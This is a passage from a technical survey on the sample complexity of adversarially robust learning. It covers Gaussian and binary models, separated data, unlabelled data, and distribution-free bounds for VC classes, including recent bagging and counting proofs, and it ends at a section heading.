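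Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so its contribution to $r\|\hat w\|_1$ is of order $rd\sigma/\sqrt n$. This falls below the mean margin once $n$ exceeds the order of $r^2\sigma^2 = c_1^2r^2\sqrt d$. In the example, about six examples bring the robust error down to 1%. With $d = 100$, and the noise again set so that one example gives an ordinary error of 1%, about three examples are enough.

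### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every algorithm, and its proof has four steps.

1. Draw each coordinate of $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution. Given the sample, $\mu$ is again normally distributed, with mean $m = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels.
2. Given the sample, a new positive input is therefore normal with mean $m$, and a new negative input is normal with mean $-m$ and the same covariance.
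3. If no coordinate of $m$ exceeds $r$ in size, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.
4. Each coordinate of $m$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$. With probability at least $1 - 1/d$, none of the $d$ coordinates exceeds $2\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times this value. Step 3 therefore applies with at least that probability whenever
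$$n \le \frac{r^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}.$$

Substituting $\sigma = c_1d^{1/4}$ gives a lower bound of $c\,r^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ with $c = c_1^2/8$. The averaging rule gives an upper bound of $C\,r^2\sqrt d$ for radii between $\frac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$. Below that range, a single example is still enough. The published constant is $C = 64$, for $c_1$ up to $1/32$.

| Dimension $d$ | Range of $r$ for the upper bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
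|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.079 to 0.25 | $2.2\,c\,r^2$ | $10\,C\,r^2$ |
| 10,000 | 0.025 to 0.25 | $10.9\,c\,r^2$ | $100\,C\,r^2$ |

At a fixed radius, the hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies the lower bound by 5 and the upper bound by 10. Doubling the radius quadruples both bounds.

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes entirely from the noise level. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed as $d$ grew, the dimension would appear only in the logarithm, where it would lower the bound. The $\sqrt d$ therefore depends on the data being about as noisy as they can be while one example still suffices without an adversary. The bound also averages over all positions of the centres. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy, and that an algorithm with good prior information about $\mu$ could do better.

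The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension $d$, but its constants make it uninformative at ordinary image sizes. At $r = \frac14$, the lower bound does not exceed one example until $d$ reaches about 26 million, even at the highest noise for which one example gives an ordinary error of 1%, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

The adversary in step 3 uses the training sample and the true label, but not the classifier. It shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount. The bound therefore also holds without an adversary if each coordinate of the class centres may move by up to $r$ between training and testing.

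Stability bounds capture almost none of this sample cost. At $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 6.5$, inputs have a Euclidean length of about 660. For $r = \frac14$, the formulas for regularised convex learning then give a sufficient sample size only about 1.9 times as large as without an adversary. The Lipschitz constant contributes a factor of 1.08 and the longer comparison vector a factor of 1.78. As $d$ grows, this ratio approaches 1.78, while the true ratio grows almost as fast as $\sqrt d$. The two differ because the stability bound without an adversary is already of order $\sqrt d$, although one example is enough in that case. A ratio of two upper bounds can therefore understate the sample cost as well as overstate it.

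### Binary inputs and a rule that removes the cost

Schmidt and colleagues compare the Gaussian model with one in which every coordinate of the input is $+1$ or $-1$. A hidden corner of the cube represents the positive class, and the opposite corner represents the negative class. Each coordinate of an input matches its class corner with probability $\frac12 + b$. One example again gives an ordinary error of 1% if $b$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. At $d = 10{,}000$, $b = 0.123$ is enough, which means each coordinate matches about 62% of the time.

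Linear classifiers pay heavily for robustness here. When $b$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$ and $r$ is below $3b$, any method that returns a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12 - \gamma$ if $n$ is below a constant times

$$\frac{r^2\gamma^2d}{\log(d/\gamma)}.$$

For fixed $\gamma$ and $r$ of order $b$, this is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, as in the Gaussian model. Once $r$ reaches $3b$ (0.37 in the example), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of the number of training examples.

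Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before classifying removes the problem. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate, so rounding recovers the original input. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every $r < 1$, whatever the dimension. This relies on knowing in advance that each coordinate takes only two values and that they are more than $2r$ apart.

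The two models are equally easy to learn without an adversary, so ordinary sample complexity does not determine robust sample complexity. Non-linear classifiers do not avoid the larger sample requirement in the Gaussian model, as they do in the other model, because the Gaussian lower bound also applies to them.

### Measurements on three image collections

Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The subsets were balanced between classes, and each larger one contained the smaller ones. They measured robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best accuracy over several training radii and, on SVHN, over two network sizes.

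Robust accuracy required more training images than ordinary accuracy, most clearly on SVHN, which has more than 600,000. Ordinary accuracy levelled off there at a much smaller sample size. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unperturbed images. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy was small.

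Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so based on the binary model, rounding them should help. Replacing the first layer of the network with two fixed threshold filters significantly reduced the number of images needed for the same robust accuracy. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary. The original MNIST network could have learned these filters, so part of the sample cost measured on MNIST came from the architecture rather than the data. The same may be true of CIFAR-10, where a better architecture may exist but had not been found.

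### Sharp rates for overlapping Gaussians

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the best classifier has a robust error far below the fixed target of 1%. Dan and colleagues instead asked how fast a learner can approach the best robust risk when the classes may overlap. They allow any covariance matrix and any norm, and require no prior distribution on the class centres.

Let $a$ be the distance from the origin, in units of the noise, that remains after the adversary has moved a class mean as close to the origin as it can. For identity covariance and an $\ell_2$ adversary, $a = \|\mu\|_2 - r$. The best robust risk is $\bar\Phi(a)$, and Dan and colleagues construct a learner whose excess robust risk is, with high probability, of order at most

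$$a\,e^{-a^2/2}\,\frac dn.$$

For every learner, there is a Gaussian problem with the same $a$ on which the excess robust risk is at least of order $e^{-(1/2+o(1))a^2}d/n$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $a$ grows. The proof reduces the problem to ordinary classification. If the adversary always applies the one shift that brings each class mean closest to the origin, the robust problem becomes an ordinary Gaussian problem with centres at distance $a$ from the origin. The best classifier and the best risk are the same in both problems, so the excess robust risk is at least the excess risk in the ordinary problem. Every ordinary problem with centres at distance $a$ arises in this way, so the lower bound already known for those problems also applies to the robust ones.

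The dimension enters as $d/n$ at every radius, and the radius enters only through $a$. For an $\ell_2$ adversary and identity covariance, the exponential factor in the excess risk rises by

$$e^{\,r\|\mu\|_2 - r^2/2}.$$

With $\|\mu\|_2 = 3$, the increase is a factor of about 12 at $r = 1$ and 55 at $r = 2$. If $r$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|_2$, the increase is only a constant factor. If both $r$ and $\|\mu\|_2$ are of order $\sqrt d$, it can be exponential in $d$.

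These factors are large mostly because the excess risk is so small without an adversary. The best achievable risk, $\bar\Phi(a)$, also falls as $e^{-a^2/2}$. Apart from powers of $a$, the excess risk is therefore about $d/n$ times the best risk, with or without an adversary. Coming within 10% of the best risk takes on the order of $10d$ examples at any radius, while coming within a fixed 0.1 percentage points takes many more at a large radius. For overlapping Gaussians, the sample cost therefore depends on whether accuracy is measured relative to the best risk or in absolute terms, and it arises because the adversary raises the best risk.

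The learner first estimates the mean and covariance. It then computes the adversary's best shift for those estimates and uses the linear classifier that is optimal for the shifted means. The averaging rule does not always converge to the best robust classifier. Dan and colleagues simulated both methods in 50 dimensions with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and up to 12,800 examples, and the excess risk of the averaging rule levelled off above zero.

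In one setting, the first coordinate of the mean is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1, so the adversary can cancel all but the first. Even with unlimited data, the averaging rule puts weight on all 50 coordinates and has a robust error of 19.9%. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%.

### When more data widens the gap

Ignoring those 49 coordinates increases the error when there is no adversary. In this example, the averaging rule then has an error of 9.6%, and the best robust classifier has an error of 13.6%. No classifier has the lowest error both with and without an adversary, even with unlimited data.

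*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that the same conflict arises in Gaussian models with two or three classes of unequal size. For example, suppose two classes have means 3 and $-3$ on a line, unit variance, and three negative examples for every positive one. Without an adversary, the best decision boundary is at 0.18. An adversary of radius 1 effectively moves the means to 2 and $-2$, which shifts the best boundary to 0.27.

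When the robust and ordinary targets differ, more data move a robust learner closer to the robust target and can move it further from the ordinary one. A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose $yx$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the weight $w$ lies between -1 and 1, and the loss is $-ywx$, which is linear. A robust empirical risk minimiser sets $w$ to zero if the sample average of $yx$ is smaller than $r$ in absolute value, and otherwise to $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of the average. The table gives the expected margin on unperturbed inputs, which is 1 for the best ordinary model.

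| Training examples | Ordinary training | Robust, $r = 0.5$ | Robust, $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At $r = 0.5$, the difference between ordinary and robust training widens from 0.06 to 0.11 and then narrows to 0.02. At $r = 1.5$, it grows from 0.38 to 0.98. This widening with more data is the effect that gives *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) its title. (The gap here is between two models on the same test data, not between one model's risk and its training loss.)

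The robustly trained model gets worse with more examples at $r = 1.5$ because the adversary can reverse a coordinate whose mean is only 1. With a small sample, the learner often overestimates that mean and uses the coordinate, but with a large sample it estimates the mean more accurately and drops the coordinate. When the radius is only slightly above the mean and the data are noisier, more examples can first help and then hurt. With a standard deviation of 3 and $r = 1.1$, the margin rises from 0.24 with one example to 0.44 with 16, then falls to 0.25 with 400.

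More data still reduce the adversarial loss, which the learner was trained to minimize. At $r = 1.5$ its expected value falls from 0.17 with one training example to 0.08 with 4 and 0.01 with 16. More data do harm only on unperturbed inputs, and at large samples only when the radius exceeds the mean. So these examples do not show that robust accuracy can decline as the sample grows.

### Separated data with and without room to spare

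The sharp rates for Gaussian data apply to classes that overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) rules out overlap by assuming that some linear classifier has zero robust risk. That classifier also has zero ordinary risk, so the lowest achievable risk stays at zero up to the assumed perturbation radius, and the same classifier minimizes both risks.

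The first case is data for which no linear classifier would have zero robust risk at any larger perturbation radius. The distance from such data to the best ordinary boundary can still be a constant fraction of the data's diameter, and a classifier with the largest possible margin then has an expected ordinary error of order $1/n$, regardless of dimension. Yet for every algorithm and every sample size, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times $d/n$. This lower bound holds for every $\ell_p$ adversary with $p > 1$, including $\ell_\infty$.

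The proof uses the fact that many boundaries separate the two classes, but only one keeps distance $r$ from all the data. To find it, the learner needs enough points at the edge of each class, and the number required grows with the dimension. The result depends on the classes being separated by exactly the amount the adversary can exploit, but the radius does not appear in the rate. The hard distribution may change with the algorithm and the sample size, so the theorem does not identify a single distribution on which every algorithm performs poorly.

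If the boundary can keep an additional distance $\gamma_r$ from every perturbed input, the sample cost no longer has to depend on the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a version of the perceptron, a learning rule that changes its weights only after a mistake. For each example with label $y$, the learner finds the worst perturbed input $z$ and adds $yz$ to the weights if the current weights misclassify $z$. Suppose all perturbed inputs have length at most $D$ and the best boundary passes through the origin, with unit normal vector $u$.

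1. Every update increases $\langle w, u\rangle$ by at least $\gamma_r$, so after $k$ updates the length of $w$ is at least $k\gamma_r$.
2. An update happens only when $y\langle w, z\rangle \le 0$, so it increases $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $D^2$. After $k$ updates the length is at most $D\sqrt k$.
3. Together these give $k \le (D/\gamma_r)^2$. Each example is new when the learner reaches it, so the average expected robust error of the classifiers along the run is at most $(D/\gamma_r)^2/n$.

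For an $\ell_2$ adversary and inputs of length at most $B$ with ordinary margin $\gamma$, we have $D = B + r$ and $\gamma_r = \gamma - r$. With $B = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and target error $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the perceptron bound requires 40 examples at $r = 0$, 250 at $r = 0.5$ and 8,410 at $r = 0.9$. The stability bound for regularised learning gave 3,200, 20,000 and about 673,000 for the same problem. Both bounds increase by the same factors as $r$ grows, but the perceptron bound is 80 times smaller because it scales as $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$.

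As $r$ approaches $\gamma$, the perceptron bound goes to infinity, but the number of examples needed is still at most roughly $d/\varepsilon$, because linear classifiers have the same VC dimension with and without an adversary. Ignoring constants, the perceptron bound is smaller than $d/\varepsilon$ when the spare margin $\gamma_r$ exceeds $D/\sqrt d$, which is only 0.045 for $D = 2.5$ and the dimension of CIFAR-10. The hard case therefore arises only when the radius nearly equals the separation of the classes. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, however, $D$ can be as large as $B + r\sqrt d$, so the perceptron bound can still depend on the dimension through the length of the perturbed inputs.

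These results are consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem that an adversary does not increase the number of examples needed in the worst case over distributions, because ordinary linear classification already needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples on some distributions.

### Paying with unlabelled examples

Labels are often much more expensive than inputs. Dan and colleagues credit three 2019 papers, by Carmon, Stanforth, Zhai and their respective co-authors, with showing that a learner can use unlabelled data to reach high robust accuracy with only as many labelled examples as ordinary learning requires.

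The Gaussian model makes it easy to see how. One labelled example gives a classifier $\hat w$ that labels 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. The learner applies it to a collection of unlabelled inputs and averages them using the predicted labels. The expected result is

$$0.98\,\mu + 0.053\,\sigma\,\frac{\hat w}{\|\hat w\|_2}.$$

The first term is slightly shorter than $\mu$ because 1% of the labels are wrong. The second is a bias toward the classifier that supplied the labels. At $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 6.5$, the two terms have lengths of 98 and about 0.35, so the bias hardly matters. The noise averages out just as it does with true labels, and the learner needs about 4% more unlabelled inputs than it would need labelled ones.

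In this model, the number of labelled examples no longer depends on the radius, while the number of unlabelled inputs still grows as $r^2\sqrt d$. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled, because removing labels from a sample cannot add information. The argument also requires the first classifier to be accurate and the unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution as the test data. If the first classifier were only 60% accurate, the factor 0.98 would fall to 0.2, and the average would need about 25 times as many inputs to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, even ignoring the bias.

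Practitioners have since adopted the same method for neural networks. The extra CIFAR-10 images in the Moreau envelope experiments had labels of this kind. The gain of about 7.5 percentage points from adding these images is consistent with a shortage of data, but does not show how many images would close the gap.

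## Finite VC dimension: no extra cost in the worst case over distributions

The lower bounds for Gaussian and separated data each assume a particular kind of distribution. In classical learning theory, the sample size must work for every distribution and depend only on the class of classifiers. Without an adversary, the VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ determines this sample size. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and some distributions require that many. If no classifier in the class is perfect, reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

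Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked the same question with an adversary. Each input $x$ has its own set $\mathcal U(x)$ of permitted perturbations, which the learner knows. This set can be a ball of radius $r$ or have any other shape or size, so a bound that covers every choice of $\mathcal U$ cannot depend on $r$.

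### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats robust training

Montasser and colleagues proved that the natural learner, the robust empirical risk minimiser, can fail even when the VC dimension is 1 and some member of the class has zero robust risk.

Their construction starts with $3n$ inputs whose balls do not overlap, all with the label $+1$. For every choice of $n$ of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that predicts $+1$ everywhere except at $n$ isolated points, one inside the ball of each chosen input. This classifier is therefore vulnerable at the $n$ chosen inputs and robust at the other $2n$. No two classifiers share an isolated point.

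This class has VC dimension 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that predicts $-1$ at both points and another that predicts $-1$ at only the first. But if one classifier predicts $-1$ at both, every other classifier predicts $+1$ at both.

Now suppose the data distribution is uniform over $2n$ of the inputs, chosen at random. The classifier that is vulnerable only at the remaining $n$ inputs has zero robust risk. A sample of $n$ examples contains at most half of the $2n$ inputs. The learner has to return a classifier with $n$ vulnerable inputs, and its best choice is one whose vulnerable inputs are all absent from the sample. At least half of the unseen inputs are among the $2n$, so on average at least $n/2$ of the vulnerable inputs are too. The expected robust risk is therefore at least one quarter. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a robust risk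 above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Every classifier in this class labels all the unperturbed inputs correctly, so ordinary learning needs no examples. A sample much larger than $n$ would reveal which inputs occur, but Montasser and colleagues combine constructions of every size into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which no sample size is enough for any proper learner. A proper learner is one that always returns a member of the class.

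The classifiers in this example are highly artificial, and many familiar classes do not behave this way. Robust empirical risk minimisation works whenever the adversarial zero-one losses of the class have finite VC dimension. Linear classifiers meet this condition because the adversary does not increase their VC dimension.

### Leaving the class

An improper learner may return a classifier from outside the class. In the example, it can return the majority vote of any three different members. At each isolated point only one classifier in the class predicts $-1$, so the vote is $+1$ everywhere and has zero robust risk.

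Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. When some member of the class has zero robust risk, their learner works as follows.

1. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on every small subset of the training sample, each with about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ examples.
2. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the points that the current voters get wrong, to choose classifiers from step 1 until their majority vote is correct at every perturbation of every training example.
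3. Thin out the vote without losing this property. Each remaining voter depends on about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ examples, so a small part of the sample determines the final classifier. A classifier that can be rebuilt from a few examples, and is right on all the others, is unlikely to have a high risk.

The number of voters left after step 3 depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose predictions can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It matters because the thinned vote has to be right at every perturbation simultaneously, and there may be infinitely many. The resulting sample size is of order

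$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*}{\varepsilon}$$

at fixed confidence. For half-spaces, $d^*$ is of the same order as $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. In general, it can be as large as $2^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1} - 1$, which makes the bound exponential in the VC dimension. For $d_{\mathrm{VC}} = 10$, the product $d_{\mathrm{VC}}d^*$ can reach 20,470, compared with 10 in the bound without an adversary. No lower bound showed that any learner needed the extra factor.

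### Perturbation sets with at most $k$ points

A much smaller bound was known for adversaries with at most $k$ possible perturbations of each input. According to Montasser's 2026 preprint, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) showed in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* that a sample of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log k/\varepsilon$ is enough, up to further logarithms, and that a single run of robust empirical risk minimisation achieves this.

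The logarithm comes from counting the ways the class can label the perturbed inputs. A sample of $n$ examples has at most $nk$ perturbed inputs, and the predictions at those inputs determine every robust error on the sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ can label $nk$ points in at most $(enk/d_{\mathrm{VC}})^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ ways. Generalisation bounds depend on the logarithm of this number, so $k$ contributes only $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\ln k$. An earlier version of the work by Attias and colleagues had a factor of $k\log k$, which Montasser and colleagues reduced to roughly $\log k$ with an improper learner.

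For digital images, $k$ is finite but huge. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 8 on the 0–255 scale can set each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image to at most 17 values. So $k$ is at most $17^{3072}$, and $\ln k$ is about 8,700. The bound is about 8,700 times as large as without an adversary, even ignoring the other logarithms.

Proper learners cannot avoid some dependence on $\log k$. In the example with isolated points, 100 training examples are too few when each ball contains about $10^{81}$ of these points ($\ln k \approx 187$).

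Proper learning becomes possible again if the adversary has less precise control. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) let the adversary choose one of at most $k$ probability distributions around each input, and measure the average error under the chosen distribution, so a single isolated point does no harm if the noise almost never lands on it. They prove that a proper learner needs a number of examples that grows with $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log k$, provided it can also draw enough perturbed inputs from each distribution.

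Another relaxation compares the learner at radius $r$ with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, $(1+\alpha)r$. According to Montasser, the best previous bound for this problem was linear in the VC dimension but had an extra factor of about $d\log(1 + 1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This factor is about 7,400 for CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Forcing the adversary to fool a majority

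Montasser's preprint of August 2026 removes all of these factors when some member of the class has zero robust risk. The learner uses bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. It runs robust empirical risk minimisation on each of many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting models by a vote. The robust risk of the vote is of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$ at fixed confidence.

To see why voting helps, imagine first that every run receives its own fresh sample of $n$ examples.

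1. Fix a rule that moves each input to one particular perturbation, and fix it before drawing any sample. Classifying the moved inputs is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. A robust empirical risk minimiser is right at every perturbation of its training examples, so it also fits the moved sample perfectly.
2. For each test example, consider the probability that a run misclassifies the moved input. Known results for ordinary learning show that the average of this probability's square is at most a constant $c$ times $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$.
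3. Choose the rule that moves each input to the perturbation that fools the largest share of possible runs. This choice depends on the data distribution but not on any particular sample, so steps 1 and 2 still apply.
4. The majority vote makes a robust error on an example only if a single perturbation fools at least half of the runs. The squared probability is then at least one quarter, and Markov's inequality limits the share of such examples to $4c\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$.

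To fool the majority vote, an adversary must find a perturbation that makes at least half the models wrong at once, rather than one that exploits a weakness specific to one model.

There is actually only one sample, so Montasser draws each resample with replacement from the first $t$ examples, where $t$ is a random number between $n/4$ and $n - 1$. In $n - 1$ draws from $n$ examples, a given example never appears with probability at least $1/e \approx 0.37$. Each example is therefore left out of enough runs to serve as a test of those runs.

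### Counting the mistakes on omitted examples

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026, with a proof that uses little more than counting. Their learner, which they call binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half, runs robust empirical risk minimisation on the remaining examples, and takes a majority vote over all $2^n$ possible subsets.

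Suppose some member of the class makes no robust errors on a sample of $n$ examples. Let $m$ be the number of examples with at least one perturbation that the vote built from the other $n - 1$ examples gets wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $m$ is at most $60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, however large $n$ is.

1. For each failure $i$, pick a perturbation $z_i$ at which the vote is wrong. Of the $2^n$ subsets of the full sample, half omit example $i$, and these are the subsets that took part in the vote. At least half of them produced a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. So at least a quarter of all subsets lead to an error at $z_i$.
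2. On average over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at $m/4$ or more of the $m$ chosen perturbations. No classifier is wrong at more than $m$ of them, so at least one sixteenth of the subsets must give classifiers that are wrong at $m/5$ or more.
3. Record where each of these classifiers is right and wrong on the $m$ perturbations. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most $(em/d_{\mathrm{VC}})^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ different patterns when $m \ge d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. Some pattern with at least $m/5$ errors must therefore come from at least

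$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(em/d_{\mathrm{VC}})^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}}$$

subsets.

4. A classifier trained on a subset that includes example $i$ is right at every perturbation of that example, including $z_i$. All the subsets that produce the pattern must therefore omit the same $m/5$ or more examples. At most $2^{n - m/5}$ subsets do this.
5. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{m/5} \le 16\left(\frac{em}{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}\right)^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}.$$

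The left side grows exponentially with $m$ and the right side only as a power of $m$, so $m$ cannot be large. For $d_{\mathrm{VC}} = 1$ and $m = 60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, a contradiction. For large $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the same inequality limits $m$ to about $33\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$.

The size of the perturbation sets does not matter, because Sauer's lemma gives the same limit for any $m$ points, however the adversary chooses each $z_i$.

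Since the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, testing on a removed example gives the same expected error as testing on a new one. The expected robust risk of a vote trained on $n - 1$ examples is therefore at most $60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$. With $d_{\mathrm{VC}} = 10$ and $n = 6{,}000$, this bound is 10%.

To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1 - q$, Hanneke and Shaeiri build one vote from each initial segment of the sample whose length is between $n/4$ and $n - 1$, and take a majority among these votes. The combined classifier can be wrong at a perturbation only if at least half of the votes are wrong there, so its robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk. The final bound is a constant times $(d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \log(1/q))/n$.

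### When every classifier makes errors

If no member of the class has zero robust risk, step 4 fails because a classifier can be wrong on examples it was trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri's modified learner keeps the share of classifiers that predict each label, averages these shares over many initial segments of the sample, and uses a separate third of the data to choose the share at which the prediction switches. A fixed threshold of one half would discard how close each vote was.

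Their proof compares errors on retained and omitted examples. Robust empirical risk minimisation keeps the first kind low, and the VC dimension limits how much more common the second kind can be. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust risk in the class, the learner's excess robust risk is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \log(1/q))}{n}} + \frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \log(1/q)}{n}.$$

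This matches the best possible rate without an adversary. Montasser's preprint also covers this case, through a general reduction from his 2019 work, but its bound has extra logarithms and does not improve when $R^*$ is small.

The table compares the results for the case where some classifier has zero robust risk. It leaves out constants, logarithms in the sample size and the dependence on confidence.

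| Result | Sufficient sample size | Returns a member of the class? | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attias and colleagues | $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log k/\varepsilon$ | yes | 1 |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*/\varepsilon$ | no | $n^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ |
| Montasser, 2026 | $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon$ | no | $d^*$ |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon$ | no | $2^n$ per vote, or $d^*$ per vote with random subsets |

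For some classes, Hanneke and Shaeiri can turn the vote back into a proper learner. This requires a member of the class that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than a fraction $1/p$ of the voters disagree with the majority, and it raises the sufficient sample size by a factor of about $p\log p$. In the example with isolated points, no such member exists unless $p$ is at least the number of classifiers.

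### Leave-one-out errors and uniform stability

Both proofs test the learner on examples it has not seen, as in leave-one-out stability. Neither proof needs a small uniform stability constant, and no deterministic learner that uses its data can have one under the zero-one loss. A vote can flip where it is nearly tied, but the counting argument still holds if the vote is wrong on few of the omitted examples.

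Bagging does make the *share* of votes more stable. Suppose each run includes any given example with probability $p$. Replacing one example changes only the runs that contain it, so the share of runs that predict $+1$ changes by at most $p$ at every input. If the loss is the largest difference, over all perturbations, between this share and the true label (coded as 0 or 1), it also changes by at most $p$. So $\beta \le p$ for every learning algorithm and every perturbation radius.

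This bound falls as the sample grows if $p = 1/\sqrt n$, but not if $p = \frac12$. With $p = 1/\sqrt n$, however, each run trains on only about $\sqrt n$ examples. For $n = 10{,}000$, $\beta$ is then at most 0.01 and each model trains on about 100 examples, which may be too few for a good fit.

A stronger statement holds on average over the examples. Fix a test point, let $b$ be the share of votes for $+1$ there, and let $b_{-i}$ be the share after removing example $i$. The difference $b - b_{-i}$ is proportional to the covariance between a run's prediction and whether the run kept example $i$. These $n$ keep-or-omit choices are independent, so a single prediction cannot correlate strongly with all of them. Bessel's inequality makes this exact:

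$$\sum_{i=1}^n (b - b_{-i})^2 \le \frac{p}{4(1-p)}.$$

For $p = \frac12$, the sum is at most $\frac14$ for any base learner. With 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square change from removing one example is at most 0.005.

This does not yet bound the leave-one-out error, because that error uses a different test point for each removed example. The prediction at $z_1$ could depend strongly on example 1, the prediction at $z_2$ on example 2, and so on, as happens when a learner memorises its training data. Step 3 of the counting proof rules out this dependence for most examples, because a class of limited VC dimension cannot produce enough different patterns of errors. So bagging gives stability at any fixed point, and the limit on the VC dimension extends it to points chosen separately for each example.

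### How much "no extra cost" covers

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that, in the distribution-free setting, requiring robustness does not worsen the rate at which error falls with sample size. The constant factor may still be larger. Without an adversary, a predictor that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 has an expected error of at most $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/(n+1)$. The robust bound is up to 60 times as large. Because both are upper bounds, this ratio does not show that an adversary ever makes the expected error 60 times as large, but the theorem does not rule out a substantial constant-factor increase. Montasser's constant is also large, since his proof multiplies an unspecified constant by 448.

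These constants limit how informative the bounds are for real data sets. Linear classifiers through the origin on CIFAR-10 images have a VC dimension of 3,072, so the bound $60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$ falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about 184,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so the bound requires even more data for them.

The benchmark $R^*$ also rises with $r$, which raises the final error and slows convergence, because $R^*$ appears under the square root in the bound. In the Gaussian example, $R^*$ rises from 0.13% at $r = 0$ to 16% at $r = 2$. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of 0.01 then rises from $114\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ to about $1{,}690\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, a factor of 15. An ordinary learning problem with a best error of 16% has the same worst-case rate, so this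 increase is not an extra sample requirement for robustness in the theorem's sense. However, someone who raises the radius on a fixed data set may have too few examples to reach the same excess risk.

An extreme adversary can even make learning easier by this definition. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all classifiers on an infinite space, which is unlearnable when there is no adversary. If the adversary may replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers can have a robust risk below 1. When one of them has zero robust risk, a single example is enough to identify it. But if the two labels are equally common, the lowest possible robust risk is one half.

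The evidence for the central claim is strong for such recent work. Both 2026 papers are preprints, but they reach the same rate by different arguments, and a reader can check the counting proof line by line. The bound for at most $k$ perturbations was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### The cost in training runs

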